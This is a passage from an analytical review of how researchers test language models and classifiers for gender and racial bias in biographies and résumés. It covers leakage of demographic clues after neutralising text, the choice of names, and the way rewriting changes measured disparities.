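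They then looked for signs that a network predicting occupations used the same words, by examining the weight it gave each word when making a prediction. After training on text without the explicit indicators, the network gave "women" more weight in every occupation than it did after training on the full text, which suggests that it relied more on proxies once the pronouns were gone. Changing the word and rerunning the network would have provided better evidence, because a word can have a large weight without affecting the prediction. The network also gave some weight to "women" in occupations where it was about equally accurate for both genders.

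Saran and George report leakage tests on three other collections, which range from 26,661 to 728,321 texts. Their procedure neutralises titles, then pronouns, then names and gendered nouns. They labelled each text male or female by the more common pronouns in its original version. They present the report as an extension of an earlier submission but don't cite it, so readers can't check the accuracies against that submission.

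The table gives the accuracy of three models after all three steps. The first counts words, and the second is BERT, an older language model that was trained for the task. The third, LLaMA-2, received instructions but no task-specific training.

| Texts | Average length | Always answering "male" | Word counts | BERT | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia biographies | 117 words | 83% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
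| Long Wikipedia biographies | 458 words | 70% | 92.7% | 87.7% | not reported |
| *New York Times* obituaries | 762 words | 82% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

LLaMA-2's 82.8% on the short biographies is no better than answering "male" every time, since 83% of them are about men, although Saran and George describe all these results as well above chance. The word-count model's 92.7% on the long biographies is much stronger evidence, because the model avoids about three quarters of the mistakes that always answering "male" would produce, compared with only about a fifth on the short ones. Longer texts have room for more clues, and the short biographies, at 117 words, are the closest in length to those Nghiem and colleagues used.

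LLaMA-2's result doesn't rule out clues in the short biographies, either. Suppose it had labelled 1,000 of them, 830 about men and 170 about women. It could have reached 82.8% accuracy by correctly identifying 728 of the men and 100 of the women, which would be clear evidence of leakage. Separate accuracies for men and women would show whether gender leaked, but the report doesn't give them.

The report is also unclear about the first step, which it defines in one place as replacing titles and describes in another as leaving no gendered pronouns. The second description fits the results better, because the word-count model scored only 91.1% on the short biographies after this step. Pronouns determined the labels, so a model that could count them should have been almost perfect. If the pronouns were already gone, also neutralising names and gendered nouns lowered the word-count model's accuracy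 by only two to five percentage points, depending on the collection.

All these procedures used fixed rules, but a language model with the same instructions would leave in most of the same clues, because it would keep the person's career and interests. It might also add new ones, as models writing German résumés did by using "Fachkraft" more often for women. It therefore makes sense to train a new classifier on each set of rewritten biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, and to run it on the originals with only the listed words deleted. If the classifier does better on the rewrites than on the originals, the rewriter has probably introduced a clue.

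### What are the guesses based on?

Saran and George also asked LLaMA-2 to explain its guesses, and used a program to sort 1,200 explanations into six groups. The largest group, 28% of the explanations, relied on stereotypes about occupations. For example, LLaMA-2 guessed that a farmer who became a senator was a man. It guessed the same about someone who had played football in the Russian second division, because women's football is less common there. Another 19% of explanations combined a period and a place, 11% mentioned family or relationships (such as a "first marriage"), and 9% mentioned institutions whose members were mostly men.

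The other third came from the editing. In 21% of explanations, LLaMA-2 used a name the procedure missed, and in 12% it took the neutral "they" to indicate a man. More careful rewriting could remove the names, but it could do little to stop a model from reading "they" as male.

The word-count model found some less obvious clues. "Breast cancer" indicated a woman, while "Harvard", "heart attack" and "wife" indicated a man. (One of the report's tables lists "wife" as a female clue, probably by mistake, since the men's texts would be the ones to mention wives.) When the program changed both "actor" and "actress" to "performer", the new word indicated a woman.

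The word "air" was one of the strongest clues in the obituaries that the person was a man. To find out why, Saran and George extracted the words around each use. Military phrases such as "air force" and "air base" made up 63.5% of the uses in men's obituaries and 9.8% in women's. The report emphasises a larger ratio, 56 military uses in men's obituaries to one in women's, but this is partly because the collection has more than four times as many men.

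To test whether a model would use such guesses when recommending a salary or choosing whom to interview, researchers have to change the clues and see whether its decisions change.

### Languages, hobbies and activities

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did this with résumés for jobs in Singapore. They collected 100 job advertisements in 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each advertisement, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé without a name. Each candidate had minor weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that extra details could raise a score as well as lower it.

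The researchers then added a section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions for each combination of two genders and four ethnicities (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). One version for a Chinese man lists speaking Mandarin, leading a robotics club's hardware team and building computers. One for a Malay woman lists speaking Malay, performing traditional dance and watching cultural performances. Combining each résumé with each of the 40 versions produced 4,000 variants, and variants of the same résumé differed only in this section.

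Models could easily identify the groups. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number up to 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. In the prompt, the researchers invited the models to guess from stereotypes. They had also chosen details that they expected people to recognise. People who saw the full section did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

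The clues to ethnicity and gender were different. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but not gender. Its score for gender was 0.474 with languages alone, 0.774 with activities as well, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. Removing hobbies from a résumé would therefore do little to hide ethnicity if the languages stayed.

In the main decision test, 18 models compared each variant with the same résumé without the added section. They saw each pair in both orders and chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie, which counted as half a win. The table gives the average win rate over all the jobs when the models didn't have to explain their choices. It also shows how many of the ten activities listed for each ethnicity include a leadership post or a rank, such as "Captain" or "Sergeant".

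| Ethnicity suggested | Win rate against the plain résumé | Activities with a leadership post or rank |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

Adding the extra section improved on the plain résumé for every group. The five-point difference between the Chinese and Indian variants could reflect ethnicity, but the Chinese candidates also had far more leadership posts, which an employer might reasonably value. Tan and colleagues argue that relevance to the job is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. This addresses the possibility that a robotics club suits engineers better than nurses, but having been a captain or president could help in any of these jobs.

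A second experiment avoids the problem by removing everything from the added section except the line listing languages. The researchers reran the comparison for 98 of the jobs with four models, and the version with Mandarin had the highest win rate in all four. The gap between Mandarin and the least successful languages was 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 and 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also strongly favored any list of languages over none, with win rates of 89% for the version with Mandarin and about 76% for those with the least successful languages.

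This is good evidence that at least some models act on a detail that anonymisation normally leaves in, but weaker evidence that they act on ethnicity itself. Nearly three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might rate a waiter or nurse who speaks Mandarin as more useful, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

Tan and colleagues also had the models score each résumé from 1 to 100 and recorded how often each group reached the top score for a job. These rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the eight groups. By this measure, men's variants ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups. But in the direct comparisons, men's variants ranked higher only among the Chinese and Caucasian candidates, while women's ranked higher among the Malay and Indian ones. The evidence that the models favor one gender is therefore less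 consistent than the evidence that they favor some ethnic groups' details over others.

In the scoring test, groups reached the top score for about 30% of jobs on average, but this is weak evidence about whether the models treat demographic groups differently. Ideally, all the variants would tie for the top score, and the figure would be 100%. A variant misses the top if it scores even one point less than the best of 41 résumés, so small reactions to harmless details would be enough to produce a low figure.

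The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details and present the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. The biographies in *Bias in Bios* usually focus on a person's work and would seldom contain so many personal details, though mentioning a single language or club could still matter.

### College affiliations

A person's college can be a more ordinary clue to their race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks took 111 anonymised IT résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Both groups had one college in Washington and one in Atlanta, and all four colleges had broadly similar academic standing.

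Four open models were then given a description of Meta's culture, told not to discriminate, and asked to decide whom to interview for a job there. They favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, but the models in Tan and colleagues' experiment preferred the details associated with the ethnic majority. A leakage test could not have predicted either preference, because it measures only whether a model can recognise a group.

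Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may suggest prestige, region and academic focus as well as race. To see whether race was responsible, they changed the models' internal activity. They used a separate set of invented scenarios, which stated or implied people's race, and calculated the average activity for Black people and for white people at each layer of the model. The difference between these averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u. For any activity v, they then computed

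v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This moves every text to the same neutral position on the race direction and leaves the rest of the activity alone. They did the same for gender.

After this change, the preference for candidates from the historically Black colleges fell very low. If the models had been responding only to prestige or region, a direction derived from entirely different texts about race should have made little difference. The models also kept most of their general ability, so the change didn't simply make them insensitive to what they read. The direction could still include things the models associate with race, such as social class, and Karvonen and Marks accept that they can't isolate race as the only cause. But the result is better evidence of why the models made their decisions than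 the win rates alone.

They also found that asking for reasons would not have revealed the bias. In another test, signals of race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés, but neither appeared in its reasoning. LLaMA-2's explanations of its gender guesses may be incomplete in the same way. Explanations also did not reliably make decisions fairer. When Tan and colleagues asked models for a short explanation before each choice, the average gap between the highest and lowest groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, with some models improving and others getting worse.

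### How much comes from the name and how much from the wording?

These clues matter less if the name and pronouns cause most of the bias, since any rewriter would remove those. Keita and colleagues measured both. Five models read each of the twelve versions of their 2,484 résumés, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior hiring expert with fairness training. When the models considered the entire profile, their average salary estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In dollars, the gap ranged from $756 to $2,715.

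The male and female versions also had different descriptions, made up of the stereotyped adjectives, a leadership phrase and a sentence attributed to colleagues. To separate the effects, Keita and colleagues combined each kind of name with each kind of description in 300 résumés. Some versions had a woman's name, title and pronouns but described her as "decisive", and others had a man's but described him as "empathetic". Four of the models were still available for this experiment.

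| Model and role | Effect of name, title and pronouns | Effect of description | Both together | Share due to name, title and pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% | not detectable |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% | 59% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19% | +1.49% | +1.29% | not detectable |
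| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45% | +1.51% | +1.96% | not detectable |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% | 54% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47% | +2.85% | +3.32% | not detectable |

Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. This range probably overstates their usual importance, because only fairly large effects are detectable with 300 résumés. Across all eight cases, they accounted for an average of 0.8 percentage points of the 2.6-point gap, or about 30%. The descriptions had a detectable effect every time. If a rewriter removed only the explicit indicators from these résumés, most of the gap would probably remain.

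The models must have been responding at least partly to the wording of the descriptions, not only using it to infer gender. Every version had a title and pronouns, so "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" already identified the candidate as a woman. On average, the models still recommended more for her when her description used the words meant for men. Some of the men's phrases, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", also suggest a more senior job, but that can't explain the whole gap. In the main study, when both versions had the same leadership phrase, the male versions still had higher average estimates for all ten combinations of model and role, though the difference was clear in only six.

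Models that can recognize a candidate's race don't necessarily act on it. In a check on 504 of the versions, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates at least 98.5% of the time from the full profile. They identified only 8% of the white candidates, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. But the salary differences between racial groups depended heavily on the model. With the recruiter role and candidates of the same gender, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

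### When a clue is also a qualification

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) describes an attempt to reduce leakage by removing more from resumes at each step. The first step removes names, email addresses and links, the second removes words such as "salesman" and "waitress", and the third removes hobbies, using a list from Wikipedia. The method then repeatedly finds the words that best predict gender and deletes them.

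Removing a name loses almost no useful information, because a name doesn't show whether someone can do the job. Removing other clues to gender is riskier, because they may also describe relevant experience. If a doctor specialises in women's health, the word "women" helps a classifier guess the doctor's gender, but it also describes the doctor's expertise. Deleting "air force" from a pilot's biography would remove a clue to gender, but it would also hide years of flying experience. At the extreme, *Degendering Resumes* points out that a résumé reduced to a few keywords would reveal little about gender but lose much of the useful information.

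A low leakage score is therefore a poor goal by itself. Removing qualifications also changes what a bias test measures, because the result then applies to people whose biographies leave out part of their careers.

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) instead keeps the qualifications and measures their effect separately. It uses 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, built from US population statistics so that education, experience, names and places of residence vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do in the population. The researchers treated education and years of experience as qualifications, and the applicant's name and state as proxies. Models then scored each résumé from 0 to 100.

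Suppose S(q, p) is the average score for a group of men if we could give them the qualifications q and the proxies p of either men (m) or women (w). The effect of qualifications is

½{[S(m, m) − S(w, m)] + [S(m, w) − S(w, w)]},

and the effect of proxies is

½{[S(m, m) − S(m, w)] + [S(w, m) − S(w, w)]}.

Each formula averages two comparisons because qualifications may matter more with one kind of name than with another. Here are some invented scores:

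| | Men's names and states | Women's names and states |
|---|---|---|
| Men's qualifications | 72 | 71 |
| Women's qualifications | 69 | 69 |

The difference in qualifications is worth three points with men's names and two with women's, so its average effect is 2.5 points. The proxies account for another 0.5. If women's actual average score is 68, the total gap is four points, and the remaining point, between 68 and 69, is a direct effect that neither the qualifications nor the proxies explain.

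Yu and colleagues link these routes to American employment law, under which an employer may be able to defend a disparity that comes from job-related criteria but not one that comes from proxies. They estimated the effects for gender and race in 120 cases covering different occupations, models and résumé formats. Qualifications and proxies both had a detectable effect in 53 cases, only qualifications did in six, and only proxies did in another six. In six more, a direct effect and an indirect one offset each other and left no detectable total gap, so an auditor who looked only at average scores would have missed them.

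The direct effects are harder to interpret. They appeared in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé had no photograph and did not state the person's gender or race. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that models inferred the trait from details such as names and education. But these details already belong to the other two routes, and the researchers generated the résumés from variables they had measured, so a direct effect should be impossible unless the analysis missed something in the text. The researchers grouped variables that had many categories, which probably included first names, so some of the "direct" effect may be an effect of names that the groups didn't capture.

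The results also depend on how the researcher sorts the details. Yu and colleagues call their division one plausible choice among several. Years of experience might be a fair criterion for one job but unfairly penalize applicants for having raised children in another. Biographies are harder to sort than these résumés because a single phrase can be both a qualification and a demographic clue. "Women's health" is a specialism but may also suggest gender, and "chairs a network for Black engineers" may show leadership as well as race.

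Where a detail is hard to classify, a researcher can at least find out how the tested model uses it. One way is to add the detail to a neutral biography and to a version that states the person's gender, much as Keita and colleagues combined names with descriptions. Suppose Nancy Lee plays for a women's rugby team, and the model recommends these salaries (also invented):

| Nancy Lee's biography | Without the rugby team | With the rugby team | Change |
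|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | $80,500 | $80,100 | −$400 |
| Female words | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

Mentioning the rugby team lowers the salary only when the biography doesn't otherwise reveal her gender, which suggests that the model used the team to infer that she is a woman. Removing the mention would make the neutral text more neutral without hiding information that affects the salary when her gender is known. If the mention had lowered the salary by $400 in both rows, the model would more likely be responding to rugby itself, and the researcher would have to decide whether playing rugby is relevant to a nurse's pay. It almost certainly isn't, but the decision could be much harder if the same test gave that result for "women's health" or "air force".

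## What does a name put back into the neutral text signal?

Name reinsertion requires a researcher to choose new names for a neutral biography, but no first name signals only gender and race. "Carole" and "Madison" both suggest a white American woman, but Carole is probably decades older. Names can also suggest class or nationality. Some are much more common than others, and a model may process a common name as one token and split a rare one into several. If a model recommends a lower salary for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", any of these differences could be responsible.

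### Choosing 320 names

Nghiem and colleagues wanted 40 men's and 40 women's names for each of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They drew mainly on a set of 136,000 first names from the voter files of six Southern states, which estimates how likely a person with each name is to belong to each group. They dropped names that appeared fewer than 200 times and chose at random from the remaining names above a probability threshold. This left too few names for Hispanic men and for Asians of either gender, so they added some from a smaller set based on mortgage records.

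The threshold is 0.8 in the main text and 0.9 in the appendix. The appendix also has 0.8 for the Asian names from the mortgage records, so perhaps 0.9 applied to the voter files and 0.8 was the lowest value for any name. At 0.8, one in five people with the name may belong to another group.

The rule for gender was much looser. Nghiem and colleagues looked up each name in Social Security records and assigned it to whichever gender had it more often, so a name that was 51% female would count as a woman's name. Their men's list includes Parker and Drew, which Americans also give to girls. Ambiguous names like these probably shrink the measured gap between men's and women's names.

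The list of Asian women's names includes "An", "In" and "My", which are also common English words. With "My", the dentist's biography would begin "The candidate's name is My" and later mention "My and their staff". If this ambiguity lowered the tested model's recommendation by $1,000 for each of the three names, the average for all 40 Asian women's names would fall by $75.

Differences in the ages the names suggest could matter more, because they affect many names at once. The white women's names range from Carole and Jeanne to Kaitlyn and Madison, while several of the Black men's names, such as Devante, Jalen and Tevin, became popular only around 1990. Nghiem and colleagues did not match the groups on age or popularity, though they acknowledge that name popularity in the training data may explain some of their results.

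### What people and models infer from names

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, measured some of these associations. They used 30 full names, such as Lakisha Washington and Greg Walsh, to test models' decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage. They also asked ten volunteers what each name suggested by itself. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97.3% of the time, but they inferred other things too:

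| Names | Rated lower in social status | Rated foreign-born | Average familiarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 3.95 |
| Black | 56% | 0% | 3.01 |
| Hispanic | not given | 95% | 3.95 |

Because of the second column, Morla and colleagues do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race. Four language models also identified every name's race, but their class ratings differed. One rated 93% of the Black names as lower in status, and another rated none that way.

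The names also differed in how easy they were to pronounce, which may have affected the scores. In several of the hiring tests, white men's names scored lowest, by a small margin. Morla and colleagues had expected white names to be the easiest to pronounce, which would have made pronunciation an unlikely explanation. But the volunteers found white names slightly harder than the others, and Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest of all. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, white men still scored lowest in three of the four tests with a clear result. This is weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation, since other hard names remained.

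A first name within other text may be a much weaker signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a line giving the user's first name before questions about health, pay and the law. They asked models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. For names strongly associated with Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on which of three name lists they used. Llama 3.1 8B did so 4.7% to 11.2% of the time.

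The biographies in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment also contain only a first name, so many of the names may have signalled race less clearly than the probabilities from voter files suggest. But a model that answers "unknown" could still respond differently to the name, so these figures don't rule out an effect on salaries.

### Separating gender, age, popularity and race

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate four of these signals in small models that can run on researchers' own computers. They wrote 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked the models which of two names fitted better. In half of the pairs, both names had the same gender, but one was among the 500 most popular of the 1980s and the other among the 500 most popular of the 2010s. The other half paired a man's name with a woman's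 from the same decade.

The abstract mentions six models, but the 300,000 responses came from five, 60,000 from each. The versions of Llama and Gemma also differ between the paper's tables. The table below shows how each feature changed the log-odds of choosing a name. Positive numbers mean the feature made the choice more likely.

| Model | Female | Older | More popular | More associated with white people |
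|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The largest effect, 0.79, would raise the probability of choosing a name from 50% to 69%. All five models preferred women's names, and gender had the largest effect in every model except Phi. Popularity and association with white people are matters of degree, so the sizes of their effects depend on the units used and can be compared with the effect of gender only roughly.

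The preference for older names is partly reasonable, because some sentences mention a 45th birthday, a 20th high school reunion or filing taxes, which don't fit someone born in the 2010s. The result therefore shows that models can infer age from a name, but it is poor evidence that they favour older people.

These numbers can't predict salary gaps, because the models had to choose between two names, while a salary test presents one at a time. The order of the names mattered more than anything else in that choice, and the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Still, the averages for age and popularity are more than three times the average for race. If a researcher's white names are older and more common than their Black names, those differences could easily explain some of the apparent racial gap.

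Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that the number of tokens in a name affected how often models chose it. But An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, concluded that demographic associations and the way names are split into tokens both contribute to differences in how models treat people. The two results may be compatible. Bhetwal and colleagues used only popular names, which probably vary little in token length, while tests of racial bias often compare common white names with rarer Black, Hispanic or Asian ones. An also found that token length is correlated with demographic group, so token counts are worth checking in any new list of names.

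### A gendered name followed by "they"

Putting a gendered name back into neutral text creates an unusual combination of name and pronoun, as in "Brett earned their dental degree". A model might read "their" as leaving Brett's gender unstated, as a sign that Brett is nonbinary, or as a mistake.

If "they" had the same effect on the salary for every name, the effect would cancel out when the researcher compared names. But "they" could also weaken the signal of gender. Suppose a model recommends $1,000 more for "Mark" with "he" than for "Nancy" with "she", but only $400 more when both have "they". A researcher who reinserted names but kept neutral pronouns would then measure less than half the difference that the model would produce with ordinary biographies. The gap could also grow, for instance if the model recommended lower salaries for nonbinary people and inferred that "Nancy" was nonbinary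 more often than it did for "Mark".

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (the résumé audit from April 2026) provides some evidence about "they", though not with gendered names. It used 25 names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as Jordan and Casey, and added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each. Seven older models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, then judged 120 résumés under every name. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports the following patterns:

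| Pronouns | Hiring | Qualification rating | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/her | usually hired more often than he/him | usually higher than he/him | lower than he/him in five of seven models |
| they/them | no consistent difference from he/him | generally the highest of the three | lower than he/him in some models, higher in others |

With the basic prompt, qualification ratings for "they/them" and "he/him" differed by a statistically significant amount in six of the seven models, while ratings for "she/her" and "he/him" did so in only two. "They" was therefore not a midpoint between "he" and "she" in these ratings. In two models, the pay gap between men and women was about twice as large with pronouns as in a separate test with gendered names, so the choice of signal affected the result.

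Writing "(they/them)" after a name states a person's pronouns more explicitly than just using "their" in a biography, and models may well infer from it that the person is nonbinary. The audit suggests that its models may not have fully understood "they/them" on a résumé, a problem that is less likely with current models.

No published study seems to have compared hiring or salary decisions when a gendered name appears with "they" and when the same name appears with matching pronouns. The closest evidence is about whether models understand unusual combinations of names and pronouns. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) told models which pronouns a person uses and asked them to fill a gap in a sentence. When the pronoun was "they", GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1%. The models in the original version of the test, *MISGENDERED* (2023), averaged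 31%. The better models are therefore unlikely to mistake "they" for a grammatical error.

In another test, Tang and colleagues paired gendered names with pronouns that didn't match and asked for the person's gender "based on the pronouns". GPT-4o followed the pronoun at least 98% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did so 91.5% of the time when a man's name came with "she", but only 41.7% when a woman's name came with "he". The figures for Qwen2.5 were 81.9% and 52.8%. This test didn't include "they", but it shows that a name can outweigh a pronoun even when the model is told to use the pronoun. How often this happens depends on the model and the gender of the name.

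A researcher can avoid the problem by marking each pronoun in the neutral text as a blank and filling it to match the name, so that Brett has "his" degree and Lakisha has "her" degree. The test then measures the effect of the name and pronouns together. Running the same biographies with "they" as well would show how much neutral pronouns change the difference in results between names.

### Names that don't fit the biography

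A new name can also clash with the rest of the text. Gaebler and colleagues replaced applicants' colleges partly for this reason, but dates and places can conflict with a name too. Nancy Lee's biography mentions a degree from 1998, so she was probably born in the mid-1970s, when hardly anyone named a daughter Madison. A biography describing a childhood in rural Norway would fit "Heidi" better than "Khoa" or "Lakisha".

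These clashes probably don't affect every group equally. If most of the original biographies are about white people, Black, Hispanic and Asian names will clash with them more often. A model that gives lower salaries to any confusing candidate would then appear to penalise those groups.

Morla and colleagues avoided most clashes by using short invented profiles with no pronouns, ages or locations, and no school or employer that would suggest a person's group. The profiles therefore lack some of the detail that makes real biographies useful. A recruiter rated the hiring profiles fairly realistic, at 3.88 out of 5 on average, but could not judge three of them without knowing how senior the job was.

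With real biographies, a researcher can at least check whether clashes between a name and the details left in the text matter. Because Nghiem and colleagues used every name in both men's and women's biographies, they could compare the gap between male and female names in the two sets. If women's names did relatively better in biographies originally about women, the leftover details were probably interacting with the names. For race, a researcher could have people rate how well each name fits each biography, then repeat the analysis without the worst matches.

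### Better comparisons between names

Using many names for each group reduces the influence of odd ones like "My", but it doesn't help if most of the names in a group share the same problem, such as being younger or rarer than the names in another group. A researcher can prevent this by using Social Security records to choose sets of names with similar birth years and popularity. Matching on perceived class is harder to justify, because researchers disagree about whether associations with class are part of what race means.

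The statistical analysis also has to allow for differences between individual names. A suitable model for salaries is

salary = α + βF + u(name) + v(biography) + ε,

where F is 1 for a woman's name and 0 for a man's, and β is the average gap. The term v lets each biography have its own typical salary, u does the same for each name, and ε is whatever remains. Nghiem and colleagues' model includes v but not u. For each occupation, it therefore treats the answers for "Lakisha" in 20 biographies as 20 separate pieces of evidence about Black women's names, even if the model simply reacts to "Lakisha" in the same way each time.

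Suppose salaries typically vary by $400 from one name to another within the same group. With 40 names in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about $89 from this variation alone, and adding more biographies won't reduce it. With five names in each group, the standard error is about $253. Leaving out u can therefore make a difference of $100 look far more certain than it is. This matters if the conclusion is about women's names or Black names in general, but not if the researcher only wants to describe those particular names. A simple check is to drop each name in turn and see whether the result changes.

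Running every biography without a name also helps show where a gap comes from. If a model recommends $80,000 for "Nancy", $81,000 for "Mark" and $81,000 with no name, the gap comes from a lower salary for Nancy, not a higher one for Mark. But adding any name can change the answers. Tonneau and colleagues found that three largely different name lists, two of them from the same sources that Nghiem and colleagues used, changed models' answers in almost the same way compared with having no name, with an average correlation of about 0.99. Most of this shared change probably came from adding a name at all, because the changes for Black and white names were also correlated at about 0.99. The similarity between lists therefore may not show that the choice of list hardly matters.

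A model may also assign a race to a person the text doesn't name. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no demographic information, GPT-5.2 usually answered that the user's race was unknown, but Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B nearly always answered "white". With models like the latter two, white names might get the same salary as no name only because the model already treated the unnamed person as white.

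## How does the rewriting change the disparities that are measured?

Removing gendered words can shrink a disparity, leave it much the same, or widen it. The result depends partly on whether the researcher edits the text a classifier learns from, the text used to test it, or both.

### Occupations before and after deletion

De-Arteaga and colleagues edited both. They trained three classifiers to predict occupations from full biographies, then trained them again on biographies without first names, pronouns and titles. For each gender g and occupation y, they calculated the true positive rate,

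TPR(g, y) = P(prediction is y | gender is g and occupation is y).

The true positive rate gap is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates in the same occupation. For surgeons, the simplest classifier had a rate of 71% for men and 54.5% for women when the gendered words were present.

A gap like this makes an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier correctly identified. If a second program with the same error rates filtered the resulting list, women's share would fall to 9.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with their neural network, and the minority gender's share kept shrinking.

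The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers did on women relative to men. The table shows this correlation with and without the gendered words.

| Classifier | Gendered words present | Gendered words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Records which words appear | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averages numbers that represent each word's meaning | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

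The correlation in the first row measures how closely the gaps follow the make-up of the occupations, not how large they are, so its 13% fall does not mean that bias fell by 13%. If deletion had cut every gap to a quarter of its size, the correlation would still be 0.85. The gaps did shrink, while overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, but they remained very large for some occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues plot the gaps for each occupation without giving an average, so there is no single figure for how much they shrank.

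The experiment that swapped male and female words measures something different, because it changed only the test biographies and not the classifier. The errors went in both directions. For example, the simplest classifier classified some male paralegals correctly only after the swap to female words. Before the swap, it had classified 7.1% of these men as attorneys.

Deleting gendered words changed what the classifiers learned as well as their input. When the researchers gave full biographies to the network trained without gendered words, it put much more weight on "she" than the network trained with those words. It had never seen "she" in training, but it started from word representations already learned from other text. A pronoun left in by mistake could therefore strongly influence a classifier trained on neutral text.

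When researchers audit a finished language model, they edit only the biography in the prompt and don't retrain the model, which was already trained on billions of sentences containing "she" and "nurse". The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much neutral text would shrink the gaps in a current model. The more recent gender swap by Yang and colleagues is closer to such an audit. It shifted two models consistently towards "nurse" but hardly ever changed their answers.

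### Rewriting only the training text

Soundararajan and Delany (2025), in *GenWriter*, edited the training biographies to change the less obvious wording that suggests a person's gender, but left names and pronouns in place. In terms of Nancy Lee's biography, they kept the explicit indicators and changed the style. The two prompts that neutralised the dentist's biography were meant to do the opposite.

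Their method uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. Here the old solutions are sentences about people of the other gender. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collected 500 biographies of nurses and surgeons, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They split them into sentences and sorted these by subject: demographics, education, work or life outside work.
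2. GPT-4o turned each sentence into a pattern, with labelled blanks for names, pronouns, places, dates and other details.
3. To rewrite a woman's biography, the program turns each of her sentences into a pattern too, and looks for the most similar pattern about a man on the same subject. If the similarity score is below 0.68, her sentence stays as it was.
4. GPT-4o fills the blanks in the borrowed patterns with details from her biography. Where the biography doesn't supply a detail, the blank stays.

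Borrowed patterns can add claims that the original biography didn't make. One nurse's biography mentions a master's degree from the University of South Alabama, and the rewritten version adds that she first completed undergraduate studies at a university whose name is left blank. Another rewrite adds an average star rating, also left blank, to the biography of a surgeon whose patients rate her highly. Soundararajan and Delany regard the blanks as suggestions about what else to include, which makes sense for someone writing their own biography, but in a bias test these additions would be off-target edits.

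For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each biography as someone of the other gender would write it, without changing the name or pronouns. This instruction is much looser than one to replace the pronouns and keep everything else. GPT-4o added praise such as "dedicated" and "highly skilled".

They then trained BERT on 300 biographies in each version and tested it on 9,764 others that were not rewritten in either way. Each gap in the table is the men's true positive rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

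| Training biographies | Accuracy | Gap for nurses | Gap for surgeons |
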